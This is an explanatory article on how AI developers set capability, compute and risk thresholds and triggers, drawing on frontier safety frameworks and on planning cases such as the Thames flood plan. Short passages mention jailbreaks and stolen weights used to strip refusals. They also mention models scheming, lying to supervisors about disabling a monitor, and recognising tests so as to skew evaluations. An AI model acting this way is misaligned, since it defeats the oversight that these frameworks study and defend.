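# How AI developers turn safety commitments into thresholds and triggers, and what miscalibration costs

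## From a general promise to a rule that can be applied

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published promises to keep those models from contributing to a catastrophe. They are most often concerned with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research itself. Such a promise gives little guidance to the staff deciding whether to release each new model and with what protections. They need to know what to measure, which results matter and what those results require them to do. Companies usually address this with thresholds and triggers. A threshold is a level of some measurement, or a described ability, at which the company's assessment of a model changes. A trigger is a rule that requires a particular action when a model crosses the threshold.

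The broadest promise of this kind came on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" means roughly as capable as the most advanced models, or more so). The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai. Each company undertook to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, to check how close its models were to those thresholds, and to keep the risks below them. According to the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risks below the thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, with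 advice from outsiders such as its home government. It may define them by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk or by other factors, so long as someone can check whether a model has crossed them.

Suppose a company's newest model answers questions about growing viruses as well as a trained biologist does. One employee concludes that the company must hold it back, because giving amateurs expert help is the kind of severe risk the signatories had in mind. A colleague who takes the promise equally seriously wants to release it, arguing that answering questions is very different from succeeding in a laboratory, that much of the information is in textbooks, and that the model refuses most dangerous requests anyway. Both can quote the Seoul text to support their position. They disagree about how bad an outcome must be to count as severe, what the company should compare the model with, and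 how sure anyone needs to be.

Companies have settled these points differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic (2023) began with nearly the same figures for what it called catastrophic risks. Its current policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), instead refers to harms such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" and gives no number. For biological weapons, OpenAI also specifies a baseline, measuring how much help a model adds beyond the tools available in 2021. A model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold even if it gives no more help than a chatbot that a rival already sells.

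### Six links from promise to action

Somebody has to write down the steps that connect a promise to an action. They run from commitment to scenario map, signpost, threshold, trigger and response. Help with a biological weapon is a good example because most published policies cover it. The commitment might be not to release a model that makes a mass-casualty attack by amateurs much more likely.

A scenario map sets out, step by step, how the harm could come about, what must be true at each step and who could see it. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped the AI-testing organisation METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, worked through the biological case in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A person with the right training could make some chemical and biological weapons on a fairly modest budget and without rare materials. Such a person might also be able to coach a novice remotely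 through messages, pictures and video. Few people have the training and fewer still would want to use it this way, but a model that could stand in for the expert would remove that limit.

The novice would still have to get the advice out of the model, either by wording prompts to get around its refusals (a "jailbreak") or by obtaining a stolen copy of its weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model and remove its refusals. The novice would then have to buy the materials, make the laboratory work succeed and release the result. The developer can monitor the conversations, while a supplier of synthetic DNA is better placed to notice a suspicious order.

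Staff use the map to choose a signpost, which is something they can measure repeatedly and whose movement shows that the scenario is becoming more likely. Karnofsky starts from the experiment that would settle the matter. Determined people with no relevant expertise would get some basic equipment and the model, and would try to make and release a weapon. Their success would then be compared with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers approximate it. They can set volunteers laboratory tasks that are equally hard but involve a harmless organism, though this is slow and expensive. They can have a human expert play a future model over a chat channel, see at which steps the advice helps most, and build quick automated tests from the transcripts. Or they can ask the model questions about biology, which was the most common method when Karnofsky wrote. A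 model that does badly on the questions is unlikely to be much use as an adviser, but a high score is harder to interpret because the questions are easier than the real task.

The threshold sets how much help is too much. Karnofsky proposes setting it where a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In his rough figures, the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a substantial chance is more than 10 percent. The companies use looser wording: OpenAI's threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and Anthropic's is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Since no automated test can directly detect whether assistance is "meaningful", OpenAI adds what it calls indicative thresholds, which are scores chosen in advance as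 a sign that a model may have reached the described ability.

A trigger has to specify an action, a person responsible and a deadline. OpenAI sends the test results to its Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior staff. The group weighs the scores alongside other evidence, including how sound the tests were, and either judges whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper tests. The company's leadership makes the final decision on safeguards, and safeguards against misuse must be ready before anyone outside the company can use the model.

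The response is the action that the rule requires. Under the rule Karnofsky sketches, a developer may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer who cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. The protections include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous exchanges, and payments to outsiders who find ways around them.

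With all six links in place, the two employees argue about a narrower question: whether a certain score reflects real help in the lab, rather than what the company owes the world in general. They also know who decides and by when.

### If-then commitments and the published frameworks

A threshold, a trigger and a response together make a conditional promise, called an if-then commitment in the field. In Karnofsky's formulation, if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if the safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky favors this form partly for a practical reason, which is that a company that expects to reach the threshold in a few years can work backwards from it to decide whom to hire and what to build. Anthropic has reported that several of its safety and security teams had to expand quickly for this reason.

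The more ambitious claim is that people can accept such a commitment even if they disagree about how near the danger is. Someone who expects models to reach the biological threshold soon will expect it to require strong safeguards soon. Someone who thinks models will take a very long time to reach the threshold, or never will, expects to pay for little beyond some testing. Both can sign because each commits only to what they will do if the ability appears.

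This works as long as both the sceptic and the worried party trust the test. The sceptic gives up little only if the trigger rarely fires on harmless models. The worried party has to accept a test that may miss something, and Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has the ability in question, so the scheme can never be cautious enough for some people. People who accept this form of commitment can still disagree about its content. In an Oxford survey of experts, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), participants disagreed about how to set different kinds of threshold and what companies should do after a breach. The idea therefore eases the argument about timing somewhat, but shifts much of it to which conditions should trigger action and what that action should be.

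Most of the practical experience comes from three companies' policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary framework that pairs dangerous capabilities with safeguards. Since it was rewritten in February 2026, it has separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its "High" level requires safeguards before release, and its "Critical" level also requires them during development. OpenAI (2026) still calls the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is based on Critical Capability Levels, each of which describes the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route.

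By December 2025, twelve developers had published such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and the number of companies behind the Seoul commitments had grown from sixteen to twenty. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. Naver and Cohere, both original signatories, are among the three developers without them. This does not necessarily break their commitments, because the Seoul text leaves developers room to use other kinds of threshold.

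Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold back companies in a race for large profits, and thought that regulation might follow in about two years. The first rules came sooner, though they still let developers choose where to set their thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers the thresholds they use for catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

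### Two errors and their sources

Any such rule can fail in two ways. A false positive, or false alarm, occurs when a trigger fires without the danger it is meant to detect. A false negative, or missed signal, occurs when the danger is present but no trigger fires, or when people see the warning and do nothing.

| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger fires and staff act** | Correct alarm: safeguards meet a real danger | False positive: the company pays for safeguards or delay that nobody needed |
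| **No trigger fires, or staff do nothing** | False negative: the danger meets no added safeguard | Correct silence: the release goes ahead without extra cost |

OpenAI says it wants tests with "high precision and high recall", which are statistical terms. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, so false positives lower it. Recall is the share of real dangers that set off an alarm, so false negatives lower it. If ten models in a hundred are dangerous, and the tests flag twelve models, including eight of the dangerous ones, recall is 8/10, or 80 percent, and precision is 8/12, or about 67 percent.

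In practice, a developer often cannot tell which box of the table describes its situation. If no attack follows a release with strong safeguards, the safeguards may have worked or there may have been nothing to stop. Anthropic, for example, called its decision to release Claude Opus 4 with strong safeguards precautionary and provisional, and did not claim to have shown that the model had crossed the threshold. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Ho and Berg, starts from that decision and examines how much such evaluations reveal about an amateur's real chances of building a weapon.

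Faulty measurement may cause either error. Karnofsky describes how testers can miss a signal because a model might show an ability only when someone words the request differently, trains the model a little further or gives it better tools. Testers can also raise a false alarm if a model seems to have an ability but is repeating answers to similar problems from its training data. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, which guards against missed signals but not false alarms.

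A company can also measure a model's abilities correctly but set the threshold in the wrong place. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic treated a certain level of ability to replicate and operate autonomously as grounds for stricter safeguards, partly to have some threshold while it worked out what the threat was. A year later, it concluded that that level of ability did not call for those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further tests. More accurate tests would only have shown with greater confidence that a model had crossed a threshold that was too low.

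The remaining fault is failing to act on a correct test result. The test works, the threshold is sensible, and the result reaches the right people, but the developer releases the model without the safeguards because a competitor is about to launch or because nobody with authority wants to stop it. Lowering the threshold would not fix this and may only produce more warnings for the same people to ignore. The outcome depends on who can overrule whom. OpenAI's leadership may reject the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, with a board committee overseeing the decision, and Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its policy anonymously. California law now adds some outside pressure. The text of Senate Bill 53 that METR reproduces requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published.

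## Mapping scenarios and choosing signposts

By the end of 2024, three leading developers had published fairly detailed lists of the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, but they had explained little about how they chose them. Karnofsky (2024) pointed this out in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* but did not blame the companies, since thorough research could have taken years while models kept improving. The missing explanation still makes such lists hard to apply, because staff who do not know which harm a threshold is meant to prevent cannot tell whether a new test measures the right thing or whether the threshold has become too strict.

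Scenario mapping is a way to work out that explanation. Staff name the outcome they want to avoid and list the pathways that could lead to it. They break each pathway into necessary steps, mark those that AI could make easier, and ask who could observe each step and how far ahead of the harm. They choose signposts only after this analysis.

### A map of one pathway

Suppose the outcome to avoid is an attack that locks a region's hospitals out of their computer systems for weeks and causes patient deaths. A hostile government, an insider with a grudge, or a criminal gang that previously lacked the skill might do this. Each pathway needs its own map. The map below follows the gang, which relies on a publicly available AI model.

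| Step that has to happen | Could AI make it easier? | Signpost | Who sees it first | Leads or lags the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A public model becomes able to break into well-defended networks | Yes, this is the new ability | Share of realistic simulated networks that the model breaks into without human help | The developer and government testers | Leads, probably by months |
| 2. The gang gets this help despite the safeguards | Somewhat | Hours that hired testers need to get past the safeguards | The developer | Leads, probably by months |
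| 3. The gang breaks into a hospital network | Yes | Number of break-ins by groups that used to lack the skill | Security firms and the national cyber agency | Leads this outcome, but lags the first smaller attacks |
| 4. It reaches the critical systems before anyone notices | Yes, though AI also helps defenders | Average time between a break-in and its discovery | The hospitals' security staff | Leads by days or weeks |
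| 5. The hospitals cannot restore their systems quickly | Very little | Days of lost service after real attacks | The hospitals and their regulator | Lags |

A leading signpost changes before the harm occurs, and a lagging one changes afterwards. Staff can sometimes replace a lagging signpost with a leading one. For the last step, the hospitals could hold recovery drills and record how long they take, which would reveal poor backups before an attack.

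An attempt succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose, using invented figures for the last three steps, that without AI the gang has a 10 percent chance of getting in and a 20 percent chance of then reaching the critical systems unnoticed, and that there is a 10 percent chance the hospitals cannot recover quickly. The product is 0.2 percent, or one attempt in 500. If a model raises the first two chances to 40 percent each, the product rises to 1.6 percent, eight times as high. Better backups that halve the last chance would bring it down to 0.8 percent.

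Real estimates would be much rougher, and the total risk also depends on how many gangs try and on the other pathways. But separating the steps helps staff put their signposts where AI changes the odds most, and they may find a cheap remedy that someone other than the developer could apply.

### Planning around assumptions that may fail

The idea of signposts comes from strategic planning. As the Cold War ended, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, were helping the US Army plan up to thirty years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends into a single most likely future, which no longer made much sense. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) proposed starting from the assumptions on which an existing plan depends. Planners identify the assumptions that could fail within the planning period and would force a large change of plan if they did.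 They then choose signposts for those assumptions, and plan "shaping" actions to influence whether an assumption holds and "hedging" actions to prepare for its failure.

Dewar and colleagues define a signpost as any event, or any reading past a set level, that plainly shows an assumption becoming more or less likely to fail. A company that releases an AI model also relies on assumptions, for example that criminals cannot get expert help from the model or that hospitals will notice a break-in. Each step in the hospital map is one of these assumptions failing. Staff can therefore draw the map by asking either how the harm could happen or what they are counting on to prevent it.

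Dewar and colleagues illustrate the method with a story about the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, taken from a book by the strategist Peter Schwartz. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract natural gas, on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. European countries had informally agreed to buy no more than 35 percent of their gas and oil from the Soviet Union. If relations improved and they dropped this limit, cheap Soviet gas could bring prices down sharply. Shell's planners worked out what a Soviet opening to the West would look like and listed people who might lead it, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. Eight years later the limit was only beginning to look likely to fall, so this signpost was a very early warning. It is less clear whether the warning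 helped, since the RAND team could only presume that Shell acted as it had planned.

The Army's own signposts varied in quality. In one scenario, other countries learned to defeat America's long-range weapons. The signs to look for were fairly plain, because a country usually demonstrates a technology some time before its forces have it, and planners know roughly how long that takes. In another scenario, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's main peacekeeper. Even UN interventions in seven conflicts in a row would not establish this. Workshop participants tried hard to find a single event that would clearly show it, but found none. The planners would have to collect instances for and against and use their judgment.

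Water managers later added a clearer account of timing. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) call the point at which changing conditions stop a measure from meeting its objective an "adaptation tipping point". The date when this happens is the measure's "sell-by date", which comes earlier in some futures than in others. For the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, they estimated that existing arrangements would suffice for about thirty years and that improvements could add roughly ten more. Planners then draw something like a metro map, where each line is a measure, the end of a line is its tipping point, and the transfer stations show which other measures are still available.

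The sell-by date only has to be roughly right, because planners monitor signposts and move to the next measure when one reaches a critical value. Haasnoot and colleagues call that value a trigger, though it is closer to what AI policies call a threshold. AI safeguards also have sell-by dates. A filter that stops amateurs from misusing this year's model may be inadequate for next year's, and a developer can plan the filter's replacement before that happens.

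### How the Thames plan moves its deadlines

London's flood defences are a rare case where planners have used this approach long enough to show how it works in practice. In 2012 the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk from the sea and main rivers in England, published a plan for the Thames Estuary to the end of the century and beyond. The defences protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion, according to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). Staff follow ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls and public attitudes to flooding. They review these every five years and update the whole plan every ten. The plan fixes how high each wall must eventually be, but not when it must be raised. That deadline moves earlier if projections of sea-level rise go up, and can move later if they go down.

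The Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river in east London, has one of the clearest thresholds. Operators close it when they expect a tide to come over the walls upstream. Each closure leaves less time for maintenance, and the agency has concluded that the barrier will stay reliable only if it closes at most 50 times a year on average. Higher walls upstream would let operators leave the gates open for more tides, and the 2012 plan called for raising the walls by 2065.

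Early monitoring gave little reason to hurry. The Environment Agency's five-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), put the recent rise in sea level at about 4.5 millimetres a year, slightly above the plan's projection. The reviewers thought a much faster rise unlikely. The Thames Barrier was also far from its limit. In early 2021 it was almost 40 years old and approaching its 200th closure, an average of about five a year.

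The agency nevertheless brought the deadline forward by fifteen years, to 2050. According to Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, the change followed from a new computer model that simulated many possible futures. The model combined newer climate data with storm surges, improvements in forecasting and the natural cycles that make tides higher in some years than in others. It changed the projected date at which closures would reach 50 a year. A signpost based only on past closures would not have triggered for years.

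A second deadline moved for a different reason. The barrier needs an upgrade or a replacement by 2070, and the Environment Agency had planned to choose between the options by 2050. In *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, it brought that decision forward to 2040. The 2070 date had not changed, but the agency wanted more time for planning and approval before construction. Until it chooses, it also has to secure land for every option still open, as *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains. The 2023 revision postponed none of the main deadlines, so there is not yet an example of the plan being relaxed.

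AI developers can separate what they will do from when they will do it, as the agency does, but their evidence is weaker. The agency has more than a century of tide measurements and a limit based on the maintenance needs of a particular machine, whereas nobody has a comparable record of how test scores relate to attacks.

### How AI developers map scenarios

AI companies usually call this work threat modelling, a term from cybersecurity and national security. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body set up by leading developers. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes threat modelling as working out how different people might use advanced AI to cause harm. Developers begin with a broad type of catastrophe and narrow it down to specific outcomes a model might contribute to.

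Meta followed this order in its *Frontier AI Framework*. The company started with a set of catastrophic outcomes and developed threat scenarios that could lead to each. It considered governments and other attackers, with both high and low skill. Staff then identified the capabilities an attacker would need. The threshold depended on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the scenarios. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) classes this as an outcome-based threshold.

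In April 2026 Meta announced a stricter successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new policy keeps the same starting point. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, and for each it names catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could cause them. Meta includes outside experts in the threat modelling alongside its staff where it thinks this appropriate.

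The results inform release decisions. In July 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) placed the model at the "high risk" threshold before safeguards, though its loss-of-control capabilities stayed at "moderate or lower". Meta released the model after concluding that safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower" in every area. Starting from outcomes makes it easier to explain why a capability is on the list, but it doesn't make the final judgment much easier, because staff still have to decide how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it.

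Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, proposes in *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) looking for the smaller skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. Apollo calls these "but for" skills, because the dangerous action would be impossible without them, and arranges them in zones that run from basic abilities to the point of unacceptable risk. One example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model could hardly hide a plan from its overseers without some understanding of what they can see.

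Apollo wants each of these skills to be a separate trigger, so that a company would have several chances to respond before the final threshold. It also wants developers to tell government AI institutes about a precursor as soon as they find one, even in an unreleased model. The institutes would then alert one another.

This reasoning holds only if the skill is necessary. If it is, a model cannot be more likely to have the dangerous ability than to have the precursor, so a model that lacks the precursor lacks the dangerous ability too. Karnofsky uses the same logic to save money on testing. Staff can design cheap tests of skills that a model would need to pass the hardest practical test, which he calls a "limit eval", and run that expensive test only after a model does well on the cheap ones.

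Finding a precursor skill is much less informative than failing to find one. Many harmless models will have the early skills, so a company that imposed burdensome safeguards when the first one appeared would be imposing them constantly. The early zones suit responses that take little effort, such as further tests or a notice to a government institute. It can also be hard to establish that a skill is necessary, since a model that lacks it may get it from a software tool or from the person using the model. In that case, a test showing that the model lacks the skill would be falsely reassuring.

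### What makes a signpost useful

A signpost has to move early enough for somebody to respond. In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) subtract the time needed to prepare and carry out the next measure from the date of the tipping point, then look for signposts that will move before the resulting date. If a developer needs six months to build a safeguard, a signpost that moves three months before the danger is too late, however accurate it is.

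They distinguish signposts that follow the cause of a problem, such as sea level, from signposts that follow its effects, such as flood damage. Measurements close to the cause tend to change earlier and contain less random variation. The Dutch team therefore watches the global average sea level as well as the level along its own coast. It also considered counting alarms that a storm barrier might close, in addition to actual closures, because alarms are more frequent and likely to reveal a change sooner. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to count the misuse attempts that its safeguards block, without waiting for one to succeed.

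Signposts that follow effects have the advantage of being more convincing. A minister who ignores a projection will probably respond to a flooded town. The difference is likely to be even greater in AI, because the link between test scores and real harm is much less certain than that between sea level and flooding. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend a mix of both kinds. In the hospital case, the developer could start preparing safeguards when test scores rise, and use reports of actual break-ins to check whether the scores meant what it thought.

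The signpost should also distinguish the scenario from harmless progress. The number of software flaws that models discover would be a poor signpost, because it rises both when criminals become more capable and when defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws. The share of flaws that attackers exploit before defenders repair them would be more informative. Karnofsky makes the related point that a model that is very good at fraud might do limited damage overall, because the first incidents would lead banks to spend more on detection. Staff who tracked only the model's skill would miss this response and overestimate the danger.

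Even a clear signal is of little use if the person who sees it cannot act on it. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to decide early who will monitor each signpost, and to accept that this will often be another organisation. The Dutch programme names a group responsible for its signposts. In the hospital map, the developer sees the test scores and can restrict the model. Security firms see the break-ins but have no control over the model, so they need a way to report to the developer. Hospital staff can restore systems, but only the people who set their budget can pay for better backups.

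The last requirement is that a signpost be hard to fake. The RAND team gives the examples of a bank robber who waves an unloaded gun and a buyer who insists that an offer is final. An AI company has a commercial reason to prefer a reassuring result, and could get one by choosing an easy test or giving the model too few tools. A model's own behaviour may also distort the result. Apollo Research warned in 2026 that "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can undermine safety assessments. Independent testers and secret test questions do more to stop a company from skewing the result than to stop a model from doing so. Combining signposts from different sources also helps, since a company that chooses its own tests has no influence over how many break-ins a national cyber agency records.

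These requirements conflict, because the earlier a signpost appears, the easier it usually is to dispute or to confuse with harmless progress. Dewar and colleagues expect a single assumption to need several signposts, and suggest that planners can wait to monitor some of them until another one changes.

### Pathways that nobody has drawn

A scenario map covers only the pathways its makers thought of, so a developer might have excellent signposts for all of them and still suffer a catastrophe that came about in some other way. The map could even increase that risk if staff take signposts that haven't been triggered to mean that a model is safe in general. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a 2002 book that develops the RAND method, Dewar concedes that planners cannot hope to identify every way a plan could fail.

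Some omissions are avoidable because someone thought of the pathway and others rejected it. Dewar opens the book with American officers in 1940 listing events that could lead to war. One suggests a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii, and the rest dismiss the idea. The 1993 report warns against shortening the list of threats too soon and recommends bringing in outsiders, who do not share the organisation's habits of thought.

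To cover pathways that nobody has suggested, developers can add signposts that are not tied to any one scenario, such as how long a model can work without human help or how many incidents staff are unable to explain. Karnofsky similarly treats the ability to automate AI research as a stand-in for research abilities in many other fields, each with its own dangers. Broad measures like these will catch some surprises, but they also rise with ordinary progress, so by themselves they rarely justify more than a closer look. When early signs suggested that the sea might rise faster than in its scenarios, for example, the Dutch programme commissioned further research and left the timetable for its flood defences unchanged.

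Regular remapping also helps if it keeps up with the technology. The Thames planners check their indicators every five years, which is reasonable for an estuary where the sea rises by a few millimetres a year. Meta published its evaluation of Muse Spark 1.1 three months after it announced the safety report for the original Muse Spark. A developer working at that speed would need to review its maps with each major model and after any incident that none of them contains. Both precautions would still miss a pathway that opens between reviews through an ability nobody is measuring.

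## Measuring compute, capability, risk or outcomes

After choosing signposts, staff must decide what to base the threshold on. The Seoul commitments leave this open, and developers and lawmakers use four types. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. A capability threshold describes something a model can do. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. An outcome threshold depends on whether the model would make a particular catastrophe possible.

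| Type | What staff measure | Who can check it | How early | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | The developer, and a regulator who can see its records | Before training, from the plan | Misses small but able models and flags large harmless ones |
| Capability | Performance in tests | The developer, and outsiders with access to the model | During or after training | Misses abilities that testers fail to bring out; false alarms when the test is easier than the real task |
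| Risk | Estimated probability and severity of harm | Outsiders can redo the sum, but can rarely confirm the inputs | Whenever someone makes an estimate | Mostly misses, if the company prefers low estimates |
| Outcome | Whether the model would enable a given scenario | Mainly the developer, which may keep the scenarios secret | After testing, before release | Misses when other tools offer the same help |

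### Compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions and multiplications). The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times as high, 10^26, with lighter duties. Developers had to notify the government before training such a model and later report the results of their safety tests.

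President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, but California law now uses the higher figure. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires developers of such models to publish a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

Compute is useful as a measure because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, but it is a poor guide to what the finished model can do. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^25 operations training a model that can guide an amateur through work with dangerous viruses. A year later, a rival with cleaner data and better methods trains an equally capable model with 8 × 10^24. Only the first model exceeds the European threshold, and both are well below the Californian one.

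The rival could also leave its model unchanged and let it reason for an hour about each question, or generate a hundred answers and keep the best. Either might improve the advice a great deal without adding to the model's training compute. Or the rival could train its model on the written reasoning of another developer's model. xAI (2025), the company behind the chatbot Grok, takes precautions against this because it can quickly reproduce advanced abilities with far less computation.

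A compute threshold can also produce false alarms. A third developer might spend 4 × 10^25 operations on a model that translates and summarises text in two hundred languages but performs poorly in biology and hacking. That model would still cross the European threshold. The Act allows for both errors to some extent, since a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk.

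*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter, to identify models that need a closer look. That seems right. Flagging some harmless models is acceptable if the only consequence is more testing, but the filter would be a poor basis for banning a release. Developers also need another check for the small models it misses, which will become more numerous as training becomes more efficient.

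### Capability, in words and in numbers

Capability thresholds are the most common type in company policies. The Frontier Model Forum considers them a compromise, since they are more closely tied to harm than compute is and easier to assess than risk. Most are stated in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's biological threshold of "meaningful" help to novices targets the right capability, but two reviewers could disagree about whether the same laboratory results show meaningful help.

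Anthropic admitted that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for these weapons, according to a comparison of 2025 policies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Outsiders are in a worse position, because Anthropic shared its more specific list of worrying abilities only with selected organisations.

xAI tried numbers instead. Under its policies of August and December 2025, it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if its dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. Strictly speaking, neither is a capability threshold. The first measures how well the safeguards work, and the second measures a tendency. But they are much easier to apply than a word like "meaningful", and MASK is public, so outsiders with access to the model can run it themselves.

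MASK contains 1,000 questions. Testers put the model in a situation where it has a reason to lie, find out separately what it believes, and compare its answer with that belief. An answer counts as a lie if it plainly contradicts a belief the model holds consistently. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a lying rate of 49 percent for the version that reasons before answering and 46 percent for the version that does not. Both versions passed, although they were less honest by this measure than the previous model, Grok 4, which had scored 43 percent.

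xAI adopted the limit of one half to address loss of control, but it is unclear what danger that limit was meant to prevent. The worry is that a model will deceive its supervisors about something important, such as whether it has disabled a monitor. MASK counts every lie equally, although one such lie in ten thousand answers could be disastrous, while a model that tells minor lies in half of its answers under pressure might only be unreliable. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not tied either limit to a threat scenario or to particular safeguards, so there was no explanation of why crossing it would be dangerous.

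xAI also made an exception when the number was inconvenient. It set aside the MASK result of a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, on the grounds that few people would use it as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the limit had no such exception and calls both limits "near-meaningless".

The limit on restricted questions was closer to a real danger, but *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI did not specify whether the limit applied only to plain questions or also to questions disguised to get past the safeguards. The filter on Grok 4.1 missed 3 percent of plain restricted questions about biology, and 20 percent when testers added an attack designed to fool it. If the limit applied to the filter alone, the first rate would pass and the second would be four times the limit. The model itself may refuse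 some of what the filter lets through, so the overall rate was probably lower.

The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June no longer contains a numerical limit of either kind. Staff instead consider test results alongside other evidence, such as human experts' attempts to misuse the model, and make an overall judgment about whether the risk is acceptable.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, reports a dishonesty rate of 1.9 percent on a revised version of MASK. The revised grading no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. That is a sensible correction, but it means that nobody can tell how much of the fall from 49 percent reflects a more honest model. The card also places Grok 4.6 below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological knowledge, although the framework gives no figure to compare it with. The model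 scored 67 percent on a test of practical virology, for which xAI's earlier card had given a human expert score of 22 percent. A reader has no way of knowing what score would have been too high.

### Working down from a tolerated risk

Any capability threshold implies some view of how much danger is acceptable, even if it is unwritten. Koessler and colleagues want companies to write that view down, as other industries already do. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

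The case for using risk thresholds in AI is that they refer directly to harm. A company can measure the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and see whether it is spending its safety budget sensibly. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues also think that companies have mostly considered whether a capability could cause a catastrophe and neglected how likely this is, which can make capability thresholds too strict.

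AI risk is hard to estimate because AI has no record of catastrophes comparable to aviation's long records of failures. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare disasters may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. Somebody also has to decide how much benefit would justify a given chance of mass death. In addition, a company that must stay below a risk limit has a reason to estimate low.

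Some experts consider the lack of data a weak excuse. The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, brought specialists together at the AI Action Summit in 2025. According to an account of their discussion, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants replied that the nuclear industry was still new when it began to discuss thresholds.

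Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for their decisions. They think regulators should eventually define the risk threshold instead, because regulators have more legitimacy to decide what risks the public must bear.

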